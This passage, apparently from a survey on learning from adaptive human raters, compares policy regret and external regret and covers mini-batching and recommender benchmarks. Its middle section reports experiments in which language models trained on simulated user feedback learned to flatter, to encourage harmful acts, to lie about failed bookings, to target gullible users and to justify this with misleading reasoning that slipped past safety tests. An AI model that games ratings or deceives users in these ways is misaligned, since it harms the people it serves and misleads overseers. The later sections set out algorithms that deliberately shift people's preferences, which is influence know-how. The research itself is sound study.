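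Suppose these judgments are right, and that one system faces either Bob's problem or Diana's at random, with the same mathematical description for both. Any objective defined on that description recommends the same behaviour in both cases, so it gives a wrong answer in one of them. The paper concludes that the correct behaviour, even if it exists, may not be identifiable from the mathematical structure alone. It also takes seriously the possibility that the judgment about Diana is paternalistic and that the trainer should leave her in peace.

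Bob's case and Diana's would look different if the description recorded everything that matters, such as whether the system told the truth or whether the person would approve of how they changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the description being incomplete. But they argue that existing methods for learning rewards from people don't capture all of that information and are unlikely to do so in complex settings. These methods tend to mix preferences with moods, false beliefs and passing temptations.

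The argument implies that the ratings can't show which policies are manipulative, so anyone who wants to remove those policies from the comparator class has to identify them on other grounds. Correcting the loss also requires evidence from outside the ratings. The formula for policy regret stays the same, but the result depends on that evidence. Suppose an independent assessment showed that each flattering answer was worth only 0.3 to the person and each candid one 0.6. Constant flattery would then total 30 and constant candour 60, so the flatterer would have a policy regret of 30 and the candid learner none. A similar assessment of the pupil, perhaps through an examination, might confirm that the later lessons were worth 0.9, in which case the original figures would stand.

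Asking the person at another time could provide evidence, but it would still be unclear whether their earlier or later self should do the scoring.

### What language models learn from simulated users

The formulas show which behaviour would score well, but not whether training would produce it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

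They used four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total.

| Setting | Model's turns | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not hearing that a booking has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
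| Action advice | 2 | Advice that leads to a harmful action they then enjoy | To leave out the risks |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues got similar results with another model family, Gemma-2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and political settings, the conversation ends after one reply and the next one starts with a fresh user. Nothing the model wrote earlier can affect a later rating, so if we count each conversation as a round, the environment is oblivious and external regret equals policy regret. The model still became harmful. A loss that rewards bad advice can explain this, but the choice between the two regrets can't, which supports those who would change the loss. Williams and colleagues similarly call the behaviour "feedback gaming", because the model mostly exploits flaws in how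 users rate and doesn't change the users in a deep or lasting way.

The action-advice setting is the closest to the running example. The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying online gambling, and the model's first message affects whether they do it. In the simulation, users who do it have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The researchers scored each conversation by its average rating over both turns, so the first message could be rewarded for raising the later rating. The model learned to omit the negative consequences, and many more users took the harmful action. This shows that training can produce influence that raises later ratings. But the researchers built the higher ratings into the simulation, and they acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

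A model can learn to exploit users even when few of them are exploitable. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and behaved properly with everyone else. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both types, the hint was instead the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use that. When the opening contained no hint, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of the exploitable users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

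The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

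The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to its behavior. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

Conversations in the main experiments lasted at most two turns, though policy regret and external regret differ most over long interactions. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is reasonable but not confirmed by the ten-step runs.

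Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was excessively sycophantic. The episode shows that flattery can reach the public in a major product, but not that the model had learned to change its users so that they would rate it higher later.

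### What simulated users can and cannot show

An experimenter can measure policy regret exactly for a simulated user by returning it to its starting state and running a different policy. This supplies the counterfactual ratings that a real person can't give. The result is informative about people only if the simulated user responds to a long history as a person would.

*PRISM-X* (2026) found large differences between conversations with real users and those in which another model played the user. The models were more sycophantic than real users but less sycophantic than simulated ones. Real users became slightly more sycophantic over the conversation, while simulated users' sycophancy jumped to a high level at their first response and kept rising. With real users, sycophancy on each side encouraged more on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less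 so in its next turn.

Simulated users also sought a personal relationship with the model at a high, steady rate, regardless of how the model responded. If a simulated user's behaviour hardly depends on the model's replies, a test that uses it will miss influence that would work on a person. A simulated user that agrees too readily may reward flattery that would annoy a person. These measurements cover what users wrote, not how they rated the replies, so they don't measure the error in a policy regret estimated with simulators. But they suggest that simulators are least reliable at reproducing the effect of earlier answers on later reactions, which is what separates policy regret from external regret.

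Training can make the problem worse. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model trained against a poorly calibrated simulator can exploit its quirks, such as its tendency to agree with the model's errors or keep to a persona with unrealistic consistency, and end up optimising the simulator's approval instead of real success. Its remedy is to train the simulator as well, so that the gap between simulated and real users narrows. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator for being indistinguishable from the particular person it imitates, which it contrasts with earlier simulators that model generic users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, are more optimistic about optimising language models with simulated users and cite a growing body of work that finds substantial promise in it.

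Better imitation would help, but it might not be enough for policy regret. A simulator can match every recorded conversation and still be wrong about histories that nobody has recorded. If no one has ever flattered a particular person 49 times in a row, the records can't directly confirm the simulator's prediction for round 50.

Williams and colleagues need less realism than this for their own purpose, which is to show that harmful behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. Their result with 2% exploitable users means that only a small minority of real people would have to rate in the way they simulated. They did no experiments with real users, partly because of cost and partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on human feedback misled real evaluators about the correctness of their answers. That study supports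 the claim that training can exploit human raters. Estimating the policy regret of a real system would also require knowing how strongly its answers change people's later ratings and how long the change lasts. A simulated user can only reproduce its designers' assumptions about these effects, or whatever its training data implies about them.

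## When low policy regret can be achieved, and when it conflicts with external regret

No learner can guarantee low policy regret if an answer's effect on a person may last forever. If the effect fades, a simple change to an ordinary algorithm is enough to guarantee it, but the learner then has to try each kind of answer on the person for long enough to see how it affects them.

### A first answer that the person never forgets

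Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that for every learner there is an adaptive environment in which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof starts from the fact that a learner has no information about the person when it gives its first answer, so its design alone fixes the probability of each possible first answer. Let y be a first answer that the learner gives with some probability p greater than zero. Suppose the person assigns no loss in round 1, and from round 2 on assigns every answer a loss of 1 if the first answer was y and 0 otherwise.

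With probability p, the learner gives answer y in the first round and loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds, so its expected loss is p(T − 1). Giving any other single answer in every round would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With three kinds of answer, the learner gives at least one of them first with probability a third or more, and we can design the environment so that y is that answer. The regret is then at least 33 points over 100 rounds and 3,333 over 10,000.

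The external regret is zero. In each round the person rates all answers alike, so a different answer would not have raised that round's rating.

In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for systems built on language models that repeatedly choose among prepared prompts and sets of parameters. In their environment, the first choice between two options leads permanently to a good state or a bad one. A second environment looks the same before that choice but swaps which option leads to which state. Any learner has an expected policy regret of at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two environments, because it can't favour the right option in both. Telling the learner which environment it is in after the first choice doesn't help. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the argument to games in which the learner picks a whole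 policy for each episode. An adversary that reacts only to the policy of the first episode again causes linear policy regret with zero external regret, and the learner can't do better afterwards because it can't change that first policy.

A single answer permanently changes a rater of this kind. For example, one user who mentions a bereavement may take lasting offence at a light-hearted reply, and another at a solemn one. Neither is hostile or unreasonable. The learner fails because it couldn't have known which reply would cause offence, and the change is permanent. The same numbers also apply to a rater whom one particular opening reply would have won over for life. A learner that missed that reply has as much policy regret as one that gave offence, although it did the rater no harm.

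The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment. A developer who knows from experience which openings offend people can have the learner avoid most of those openings, and it may then do well with nearly everyone.

Permanent offence is not the only obstacle to low policy regret. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a probability for each action and lowers it when the action does badly. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that repeats Exp3's calculations and assigns each action a loss equal to its current probability. Exp3 drifts towards equal probabilities, so with three actions it loses about a third of a point per round. If the learner had repeated one action throughout, the adversary's copy of Exp3 would have lowered that action's probability, and therefore its loss, towards zero. A person who used the whole history to predict what they would hear, and marked down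 whatever they expected, would have a similar effect.

### Holding one answer for a whole block

Both of these environments use the whole history. If only the last m answers can affect a rating, Arora and colleagues show how to turn any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret. Their method, mini-batching, has four steps:

1. Choose a block length τ greater than m and divide the T rounds into blocks of that length.
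2. At the start of each block, let the ordinary algorithm choose one action.
3. Repeat that action in every round of the block, and show the algorithm nothing in the meantime.
4. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if it were the loss of a single round.

The table shows the average ratings in the running example with blocks of 10. For instance, the first flattering answer after a candid block gets 0.4 and the other nine get 0.9, so the average is 0.85.

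| Answer in the previous block | Average for a candid block | Average for a flattering block | Average for a wearying block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Flattering | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Wearying | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

In single rounds, a learner that begins with candour tends to stay with it. In blocks of 10, flattery scores highest after every kind of block, so there is no longer a tipping point between candour and flattery, and an algorithm with low external regret over blocks has to flatter nearly all the time. External regret over blocks also includes most of the wearying learner's damage that it missed in single rounds, because a candid block after a wearying one would average 0.55.

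Mini-batching works because the person who rates most of a block is the one whom that block's own answers produced. Only the first m rounds still reflect the previous block. If R(J) is the algorithm's bound on external regret over J rounds, Arora and colleagues prove that

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the ordinary regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because each block stands for τ rounds. The second allows an error of at most 1 in each of the first m rounds of every block. The last covers any rounds left over at the end.

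Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. If R(J) is of order J^q, the first term is of order T^q τ^(1−q). The two terms are of the same order when τ is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and the policy regret is then of order T^(1/(2−q)). For ordinary bandits, q is 1/2, which gives blocks of order T^(1/3) and a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

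This is still sublinear, but convergence is slow. Exp3's external regret with k actions is at most √(7Jk ln k). With three actions and m = 1, the bound on policy regret exceeds 100 points over 100 rounds for every block length, so it guarantees nothing. Over 10,000 rounds with blocks of 8, the bound is about 0.26 per round, just below the 0.3 per round lost by constant candour, so it rules out a learner that is always candid. Over a million rounds with blocks of 35, the bound is about 0.057 per round, which requires at least 71% of answers to be flattery on average.

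Arora and colleagues did not know in 2012 whether any algorithm could beat this rate. Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in 2014 that, apart from logarithmic factors, no bandit algorithm can do better than T^(2/3) when switching between actions adds to the loss. Kim and colleagues show how the result carries over to policy regret, using an environment with a memory of one round, in which half of each loss depends on the current action and the other half on whether it differs from the last one. A person who only dislikes changes in the learner's manner can therefore be as hard to learn about as one with much more complicated reactions.

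### How long a block has to be

The algorithm doesn't need to know m, but a developer who knows it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. In the running example, this removes the one rating that the previous block affected, so candid blocks always average 0.6 and flattering ones 0.9. The block losses no longer depend on earlier blocks, so an algorithm that works only in oblivious environments is good enough.

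Blocks longer than the rater's memory can still mislead the learner. Suppose a person rates flattery at 0.1 until they have had ten flattering answers in a row, and at 0.9 after that. They always rate candour at 0.6. The memory bound is 10, and a flattering block of 20 that follows a candid one averages only 0.5. The learner may well settle on candour even though constant flattery would earn higher ratings. Arora and colleagues' bound allows for this, since Tm/τ is then half a point per round. A flattering block that follows a candid one must last at least 27 rounds to average more than candour.

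People probably don't forget everything after a fixed number of answers. Kim and colleagues also cover influence that fades gradually. For each round of a block, they bound how far the rating can differ from what it would have been had the learner given the same answer from the start, then add up these bounds. If the sum stays finite however long the block is, it replaces m and the T^(2/3) rate still holds. For example, an influence that starts at 0.3 and shrinks by a tenth each round adds up to 3, so it affects the regret bound about as much as a memory of three rounds. If the influence levels off at 0.05, the sum grows without limit and the guarantee no longer applies.

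Kim and colleagues add that the whole system has to forget early actions. Clearing a stored context is not enough if the choice of later tasks still depends on those actions. With a chatbot, the system includes the person, and clearing the chat history doesn't reset them.

### Learning by experimenting on people

A learner that sees only the ratings of its own answers must flatter someone for a whole block to find out that flattery averages 0.85, and it must test wearying answers the same way. A single flattering answer would have got 0.4 and looked like a mistake. Mini-batching therefore needs longer experiments than an ordinary bandit algorithm does, and these longer experiments change the person.

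The memory bound implies that a person's ratings recover from each experiment, but not that the person does. Someone who took bad advice during a flattering block may rate the next candid block normally and still have lost money. Other theories of learning in responsive environments make similar assumptions about recovery. According to Arora and colleagues, de Farias and Megiddo (2006) assumed that a learner can estimate the value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough, at any point in the game. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) proved that environments which allow quick recovery from mistakes are learnable in the long run. If an experiment can do permanent harm, the learner may be in the same position as the one that chose the wrong opening.

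A deployed learner that minimised policy regret this way would, in its normal operation, run the kind of experiments on real users that Williams and colleagues avoided.

### A rater for whom the two regrets conflict

A learner with low external regret can have high policy regret, as the candid and wearying learners do. The reverse is also possible, even though policy regret seems to be the stricter standard. In their 2018 paper on repeated games, Arora and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment with bounded memory in which every learner with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

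The environment has two actions. In an invented example, a financial adviser can make sober or rosy forecasts. A client who has just had two sober forecasts in a row trusts the adviser, and rates another sober forecast 1/2 and a rosy one 1. In every other situation, the client rates any forecast 0.

A learner that always gives sober forecasts earns 1/2 per round from round 3 on, and no policy earns more in the long run. A rosy forecast to a trusting client gains half a point, but the learner then earns nothing for two rounds while trust returns, so the net loss is half a point. A learner with sublinear policy regret can therefore make only a sublinear number of rosy forecasts. Its client trusts it in nearly every round and would have rated a rosy forecast half a point higher each time, so its external regret is about T/2.

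Conversely, suppose external regret is sublinear. Each sober forecast to a trusting client adds half a point to the regret against rosy forecasts, so the learner must give a rosy forecast almost every time the client trusts it. The client then trusts it in at most about one round in three. The learner therefore earns at most about T/3, while always giving sober forecasts would have earned T/2, so its policy regret is at least about T/6.

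The paper's proof contains a minor error, the claim that a learner with sublinear external regret must have a sublinear total payoff. A learner that repeats two sober forecasts and one rosy forecast is a counterexample, since it has no external regret and earns T/3. The theorem still holds because T/3 is less than T/2. The version in the main text, where either action can build trust, also fails, because a learner that changes action every two rounds has neither kind of regret. The construction in the appendix, where only one action builds trust, avoids this problem.

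With this client, policy regret favours the behaviour most people would approve of, while external regret rewards betraying trust as soon as it forms. In the running example, only low policy regret required flattery, so neither measure is safer for every person. The conflict isn't inevitable, because in the running example a learner that always flatters has neither kind of regret.

With some raters, policy regret can be more lenient than external regret. Kim and colleagues consider an environment that assigns a loss of 1 to any action that repeats the previous one and 0 to any change, much like a person who can't bear to hear the same kind of answer twice in a row. A learner that always gives the same kind of answer loses in every round after the first, but it has no policy regret, because every other fixed answer would have lost just as much. Its external regret is T − 1, which correctly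 reflects that it should have varied its answers. If the comparator class included alternation, policy regret would reflect the failure too.

### Opponents that react slowly

Arora and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that such conflicts may not arise in practice when the other side pursues its own interests. They study two players who meet repeatedly, each using an algorithm with no external regret. The algorithms must also be stable, meaning that their choice probabilities would have been nearly the same if the opponent's last m moves had been different. For exponential weights and Exp3, these differences add up to at most order m√T over T rounds. When both algorithms meet these conditions, both players also have sublinear policy regret.

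If the opponent hardly reacts to a player's last few moves, it would have responded to a different action in almost the same way, so low external regret is enough for low policy regret. The proof for one player uses that player's external regret and the opponent's stability, but not how well the opponent is doing.

This result is limited because the 2018 paper defines policy regret by replacing only the learner's last m moves with the alternative, leaving the earlier history in place. In an environment with memory bound m, this gives the same number as replacing every move from the start. But an opponent that uses exponential weights takes the whole history into account. Suppose a person's rating of flattery rises by 0.001 with each flattering answer they have ever had. Replacing ten recent candid answers with flattering ones raises today's rating by 0.01, but replacing 500 raises it by 0.5.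 The theorem covers only the small change, so it gives no protection against slow influence that accumulates.

In repeated play, two players with no external regret approach the coarse correlated equilibria, while two players with no policy regret approach what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium. This is a distribution over pairs of response rules, where each rule determines one player's next move from the other's recent moves. In a policy equilibrium, neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action once the other player's responses to the switch have taken effect.

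Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to some policy equilibrium, but not the reverse. In the paper's example, the first player chooses a or b, and the second plays c the round after an a and d the round after a b. The first player gets 3/4 for a against c, 1 for b against c, and nothing against d. The second player always gets 1. If the first player always plays a, it earns 3/4 per round. This isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because b would earn 1 if the second player kept choosing c. It is a policy equilibrium, because if the first player always played b, the second would respond with d. The two tit-for-tat players who earned 0.6 per round have no policy regret for the same reason.

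### Which of these cases a human rater resembles

A rater has no reason to maximise a learner's regret, so the most contrived environments are unlikely. But the trusting client doesn't need that motive to create a conflict between low external regret and low policy regret. Reasonably losing confidence in an adviser who exaggerates is enough.

The stability result is also less reassuring than it seems. Exponential weights reacts less to each move when the planned number of rounds is larger, which is why the total difference can stay of order √T. Nothing suggests that people become less sensitive to each answer when they expect a longer exchange. If each answer has the same small effect however long the exchange, the gap between the two regrets can grow in proportion to T. The small session-to-session increases that Ibrahim and colleagues found suggest that people do keep reacting in this way,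 though weakly.

Most people probably have some reactions that fade and others that last. They may get over a flattering answer within minutes, take weeks to recover from a betrayal of trust and never forget a serious insult. According to the theorems, low policy regret is achievable for the reactions that fade, but a single permanent reaction can be enough to rule out the guarantee. A developer therefore can't tell whether low policy regret is achievable just by assuming that raters have a memory.

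### Separating the choice of answer from the history

A policy regret of 34.6 for the alternating learner doesn't show whether it chose the wrong answers or gave them in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues separate these with a decomposition that applies to every sequence of choices. They call the loss an action would have incurred in a given round, had the learner used it from the start, its diagonal loss. The learner's excess loss over the best fixed action is then the sum of three parts:

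- Selection regret is the total diagonal loss of the actions it chose minus that of the best fixed action it was allowed to use.
- Family restriction is the gap between the best fixed action it was allowed to use and the best one in a larger set.
- The signed state effect is its actual loss minus the total diagonal loss of its actions.

The proof consists of adding and subtracting the same two totals. Only family restriction can never be negative.

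In each two-round cycle, the alternating learner gets 0.7 for candour and 0.4 for flattery, or 1.1 together. If each answer had followed a history of only that answer, the two would have got 0.6 and 0.9, or 1.5 together. The state effect is therefore a loss of 0.4 per cycle. Constant flattery would get 1.8, which is 0.7 more than the learner gets, and the remaining 0.3 of that gap is selection regret.

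The table gives the totals over 100 rounds when all three kinds of answer are allowed, so that family restriction is zero.

| Learner's answers | Selection regret | State effect | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 29.5 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Always flattering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wearying | 79.5 | 0 | 79.5 |
| Alternating, candid first | 14.5 | 20.1 | 34.6 |
| 50 candid, then 50 flattering | 14.5 | 0.5 | 15 |

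The two mixed learners give the same numbers of candid and flattering answers and have the same selection regret, so the whole difference between them comes from the order of the answers. State effects can also be favourable. A learner that flatters for 99 rounds and is candid in the last has a state effect of −0.1, because the flattered person rates that last answer 0.7 instead of 0.6.

The state effect measures what a learner gains or loses by giving an answer to a person whom other answers have shaped. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how much the learner influences the rater. The learners that always flatter or always weary the person change that person as much as any learner in the table does, but their state effect is zero because the diagonal loss is based on their actual history.

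A learner can limit this effect by changing its answer less often. Kim and colleagues analyse a "lazy" form of exponential weights. After each round, the learner usually keeps its current action and occasionally draws a new one, in such a way that each action is as likely in any given round as under the ordinary algorithm. Each change of action affects at most m later ratings. If every loss depends on at most the last m actions and the current one, the policy regret with K actions is at most

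2√(ln K × (T/8 + m(T − 1))).

For three actions, m = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.022 per round, about a twelfth of the bound for mini-batched Exp3. The authors say that AI models helped them derive their proofs, but this proof uses established methods.

The better bound requires the learner to see the diagonal loss of every action after every round. A developer can often get this information from software by running copies of it with different histories, but can't do this with a person. Independent evaluators could supply part of the information under strict conditions. A learner that sees only the ratings it actually gets must go back to blocks and the T^(2/3) rate.

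Changing less often isn't always an improvement. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the lazy algorithm did better than the ordinary one when mixed histories raised the loss and worse when they lowered it, although both chose each action with the same probabilities. In an experiment with a language model that wrote database queries over several turns of dialogue, the lazy algorithm made far fewer changes, but its estimated loss was almost the same. None of these experiments involved human raters, so they don't show whether people reward consistency or variety.

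Family restriction matters when a developer removes an option. In another of their database experiments, a system that could change only its prompts had lower selection regret than one that could also change its parameters, but it failed more often because its best available options were weaker. If a developer forbids flattery in the running example, the candid learner's selection regret falls from 29.5 to zero and its family restriction rises from zero to 29.5, while its ratings stay the same. The regret now comes from the developer's choice of which answers to allow, and someone who regards flattery as manipulation would not count it as a failure of the learner.

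## Benchmarks that can be met without changing the person

A developer who doesn't want a learner to need flattery can remove flattery from the comparator class without restricting the learner's own options. This is easy with three kinds of answer, but a platform that recommends thousands of items can't judge every alternative separately, so it needs a general rule. For recommender systems, *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) proposes comparing the learner only with patterns of choices that it could get from the person whatever the person currently prefers. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) adds a larger benchmark that a learner may be able to match only by first changing the person.

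### Menus and memory

In each round, the platform shows the person a menu of k items out of n, and the person chooses one. The memory vector v records each item's share of the person's past choices. The 2022 paper counts all past choices equally, while the 2024 paper uses a discount factor γ to shrink the weight of older choices every round. The effective memory horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, roughly the last 100 choices carry most of the weight.

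A preference model uses the memory vector v to give each item i a score f_i(v) between a minimum λ and 1. The person picks item i from a menu with probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the menu's items. The platform then gets a reward that depends on the chosen item and can change from round to round. The memory vector corresponds to the rater's state, although this person chooses items rather than rating them.

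In an invented example, a news site offers gossip, politics and science, and shows two at a time. Politics and science always score 1. Gossip scores 0.5 plus its share of the person's memory, up to a maximum of 1. A person who has never chosen gossip therefore gives it 0.5, and one who has chosen it at least half the time gives it 1.

The site may pick its menus at random. An item distribution, which gives the probability that the person chooses each item, is instantaneously realizable at a memory vector v if some random choice of menus would produce it in the next round. It is everywhere instantaneously realizable if this holds at every possible memory vector. Agarwal and Brown call the set of all such distributions the EIRD set.

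### The menu-time test

The 2024 paper gives a quick test of whether a target distribution x is realizable at v. The menu time of item i is

μ_i = k × (x_i / f_i(v)) / (x_1 / f_1(v) + ... + x_n / f_n(v)),

and the target is realizable exactly when no item has a menu time above 1. The formula divides x_i by the item's score because an unpopular item has to appear more often to win the same share of choices. If all scores are equal, the menu time is simply the fraction of menus that include the item. If they differ, it is a weighted fraction in which a menu counts for less the higher its total score. Either way it can't exceed 1, since no item can appear on more than every menu.

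| Target for gossip, politics and science | Scores | Menu times | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 | No |
| One third each | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | Yes |
| One third each | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |

When the scores are equal, the site can get gossip chosen half the time by pairing it with politics on half the menus and with science on the other half. A person who has never chosen gossip picks it only a third of the time, even if it is on every menu. To reach one half, the site would first have to change that person, which it can do by keeping gossip on every menu. Each time the person chooses gossip, its score rises and they become more likely to choose it again, until gossip makes up nearly half of all choices and its score approaches 1.

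Applying the test to every possible score shows that the EIRD set contains all distributions with at most a third gossip and at most a half each of politics and science. If the site earns one point whenever the person chooses gossip, the best comparator in this set earns 200 points over 600 rounds, while the target of one half gossip would earn 300. A learner that gets the person to choose the three items equally often has no regret against the EIRD set, but a regret of 100 against a class that includes the half-gossip target.

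For comparators in the EIRD set, external regret and policy regret are equal. The reward depends only on the chosen item, and the comparator can produce its pattern of choices at any memory vector, so its expected total is the same whether the person was shaped by the learner or by the comparator. This follows from Agarwal and Brown's definitions, though it isn't one of their theorems. The target of one half lacks this property, because a person who has never chosen gossip could not make the choices that the comparator requires.

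### Benchmarks that are out of reach

A more obvious comparator would be the best fixed probability distribution over menus, used from the first round. Agarwal and Brown proved in 2022 that when all past choices count equally, no algorithm can have sublinear regret against it, even if it knows the preference model exactly. In their example, items a and b give high rewards for the first two thirds of the rounds. To collect them, the platform has to show a and b together nearly every time, so the person has almost no memory of item c and gives it a low score. In the last third, c may become the only item that gives any reward. A platform that had shown b and c from the start would have lost half the early reward, but its user would now readily choose c. The platform that showed a and b can't build up that taste in time. If it had prepared for c and c had then given no reward, it would have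 had regret from the early reward it gave up.

They also rule out a benchmark based on the person's starting preferences, meaning the set of distributions that were realizable when all items had equal shares of the memory. In this example, items 1 and 2 begin with equal scores, so the person chooses each equally often from a menu of the two. Each time the person chooses item 1, its score rises and item 2's falls. Once item 1 makes up half of the memory, the person chooses item 2 from the same menu only about a quarter of the time. The choices needed to meet the benchmark would therefore change the preferences it is based on.

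In *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) use a much more demanding comparator, the best sequence of actions of any kind, scored on the states it would have produced. They liken their measure to policy regret. In their model, a hidden number between 0 and 1 multiplies all of a user's click rates, and each advertisement pulls that number towards its own level. The model's form comes from experiments on Google's advertising by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who showed random groups of users different mixes of advertisements and tracked how often they clicked.

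Suppose a misleading advertisement has a click rate of 0.9 with a fully trusting user but lowers trust to 0.2, while an honest one has a click rate of 0.6 and keeps trust at 1. As with the financial adviser's client, low external regret requires the learner to exploit the user's trust, here by showing the misleading advertisement almost always. The learner ends up with 0.18 clicks per round, while always showing the honest advertisement would get 0.6. Khosravi and colleagues show that standard algorithms with no external regret can have linear regret against their benchmark. Their own algorithms have sublinear regret, for instance of order T^(2/3) when trust changes at a moderate speed. This is possible because only one number describing the user changes, in a known way and at a roughly known speed.

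### Adapting to the person or moving them

The 2024 algorithm for the EIRD set starts by estimating the person's scores. It shows a series of menus that share one item and counts how often the person prefers each of the others to it. In ordinary rounds, it picks a target distribution, uses the menu times to find random menus that produce it, and shifts the target towards items that gave high rewards. The estimates go out of date because the person's memory changes as they choose. The algorithm therefore repeats the measurement whenever the memory has drifted too far, and drops targets that are no longer realizable.

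If the memory horizon is about T^c rounds, with c between 0 and 1, the regret is of order T^(1−c/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of items and the preference model. Regret grows more slowly when the memory is longer, because the estimates stay valid for longer. It is of order T^(3/4) with undiscounted memory, where c is 1, and of order T^(7/8) with a horizon of √T, such as 100 rounds out of 10,000. The guarantee requires that the scores change smoothly with the memory and that the minimum score λ is at least k/n.

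A minimum score matters because the EIRD set can be very small without one. In 2022, Agarwal and Brown proved that the set comes close to every sufficiently varied distribution if the minimum score, λ, is large enough. For example, with 100 items, menus of two and no score below 0.4, a platform can spread a person's choices evenly over any ten items, whatever they currently prefer. But the other extreme is possible with ten items and menus of two, if a person's score for each item is 0.01 plus 0.99 times its share of their memory. If their past choices are spread evenly over nine of the items, the missing item scores 0.01 and the others score 0.12 each, so the person chooses the missing one in at most 1 of 13 rounds on average. The same limit applies to every item, and ten shares of at most 1/13 can't add up to 1, so the EIRD set is empty.

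The larger benchmark, the smoothed simplex, is meant for people like this. It contains every item distribution, each mixed with a small share φ of uniform choice. With φ = 0.08, which the theorem permits for this person, up to 92.8% of choices can go to a single item. When all items have equal shares of the memory, the platform can't get any item chosen more than half the time. Once one item makes up 92.8% of the memory, the person chooses it about 98% of the time when it is on the menu, so the pattern sustains itself. Agarwal and Brown require scores to be roughly proportional to memory shares, and say that a platform may then be able to "persuade the agent to pick the best item in nearly every round".

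The algorithm for this benchmark works by changing the person. It first shows the same k items until they fill the memory, then keeps showing the items the person remembers least until all items have nearly equal shares of the memory. This removes the person's initial tastes. After a learning stage, the algorithm picks a target distribution and holds it for a block of rounds long enough to move the memory vector to it. It then uses the average rewards to choose the next target. The blocks resemble those of mini-batching, except that the learner also chooses which state each block should produce.

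The regret of this algorithm is of order T^(1−c/2) + T^((1+c)/2), again leaving out the smaller factors. It is lowest at c = 1/2, where the memory horizon is √T and the regret is of order T^(3/4). The learner has trouble estimating preferences if the memory is shorter, and can't move the person fast enough if it is longer. At c = 1 there is no guarantee.

In 2022, Agarwal and Brown argued that varied recommendations also make learning easier, because a platform can't optimise over patterns that may lead people down "rabbit holes" from which it is hard to draw them back. The 2024 result weakens this argument by showing that a platform can compete with nearly every pattern, including very narrow ones, when people gradually forget and come to like what they know. The difficulty of learning therefore doesn't reliably protect people from influence.

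Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, treat both benchmarks as problems of steering the person. Their comparator is the best single state in which the learner could have kept the person. They assume the learner can always hold the person's state where it is or move it to any nearby point, although the reachable distance may shrink near the edge of the set. If the learner also knows how the state responds and sees all the rewards, its regret is of order √T for the EIRD set and for the smoothed simplex. They also prove a partial converse, that if no action can keep the person near a certain state, there are losses on which every algorithm has linear regret. In this version, the algorithm for the EIRD set also steers the memory vector, though only within that set.

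### Larger targets and shorter memories

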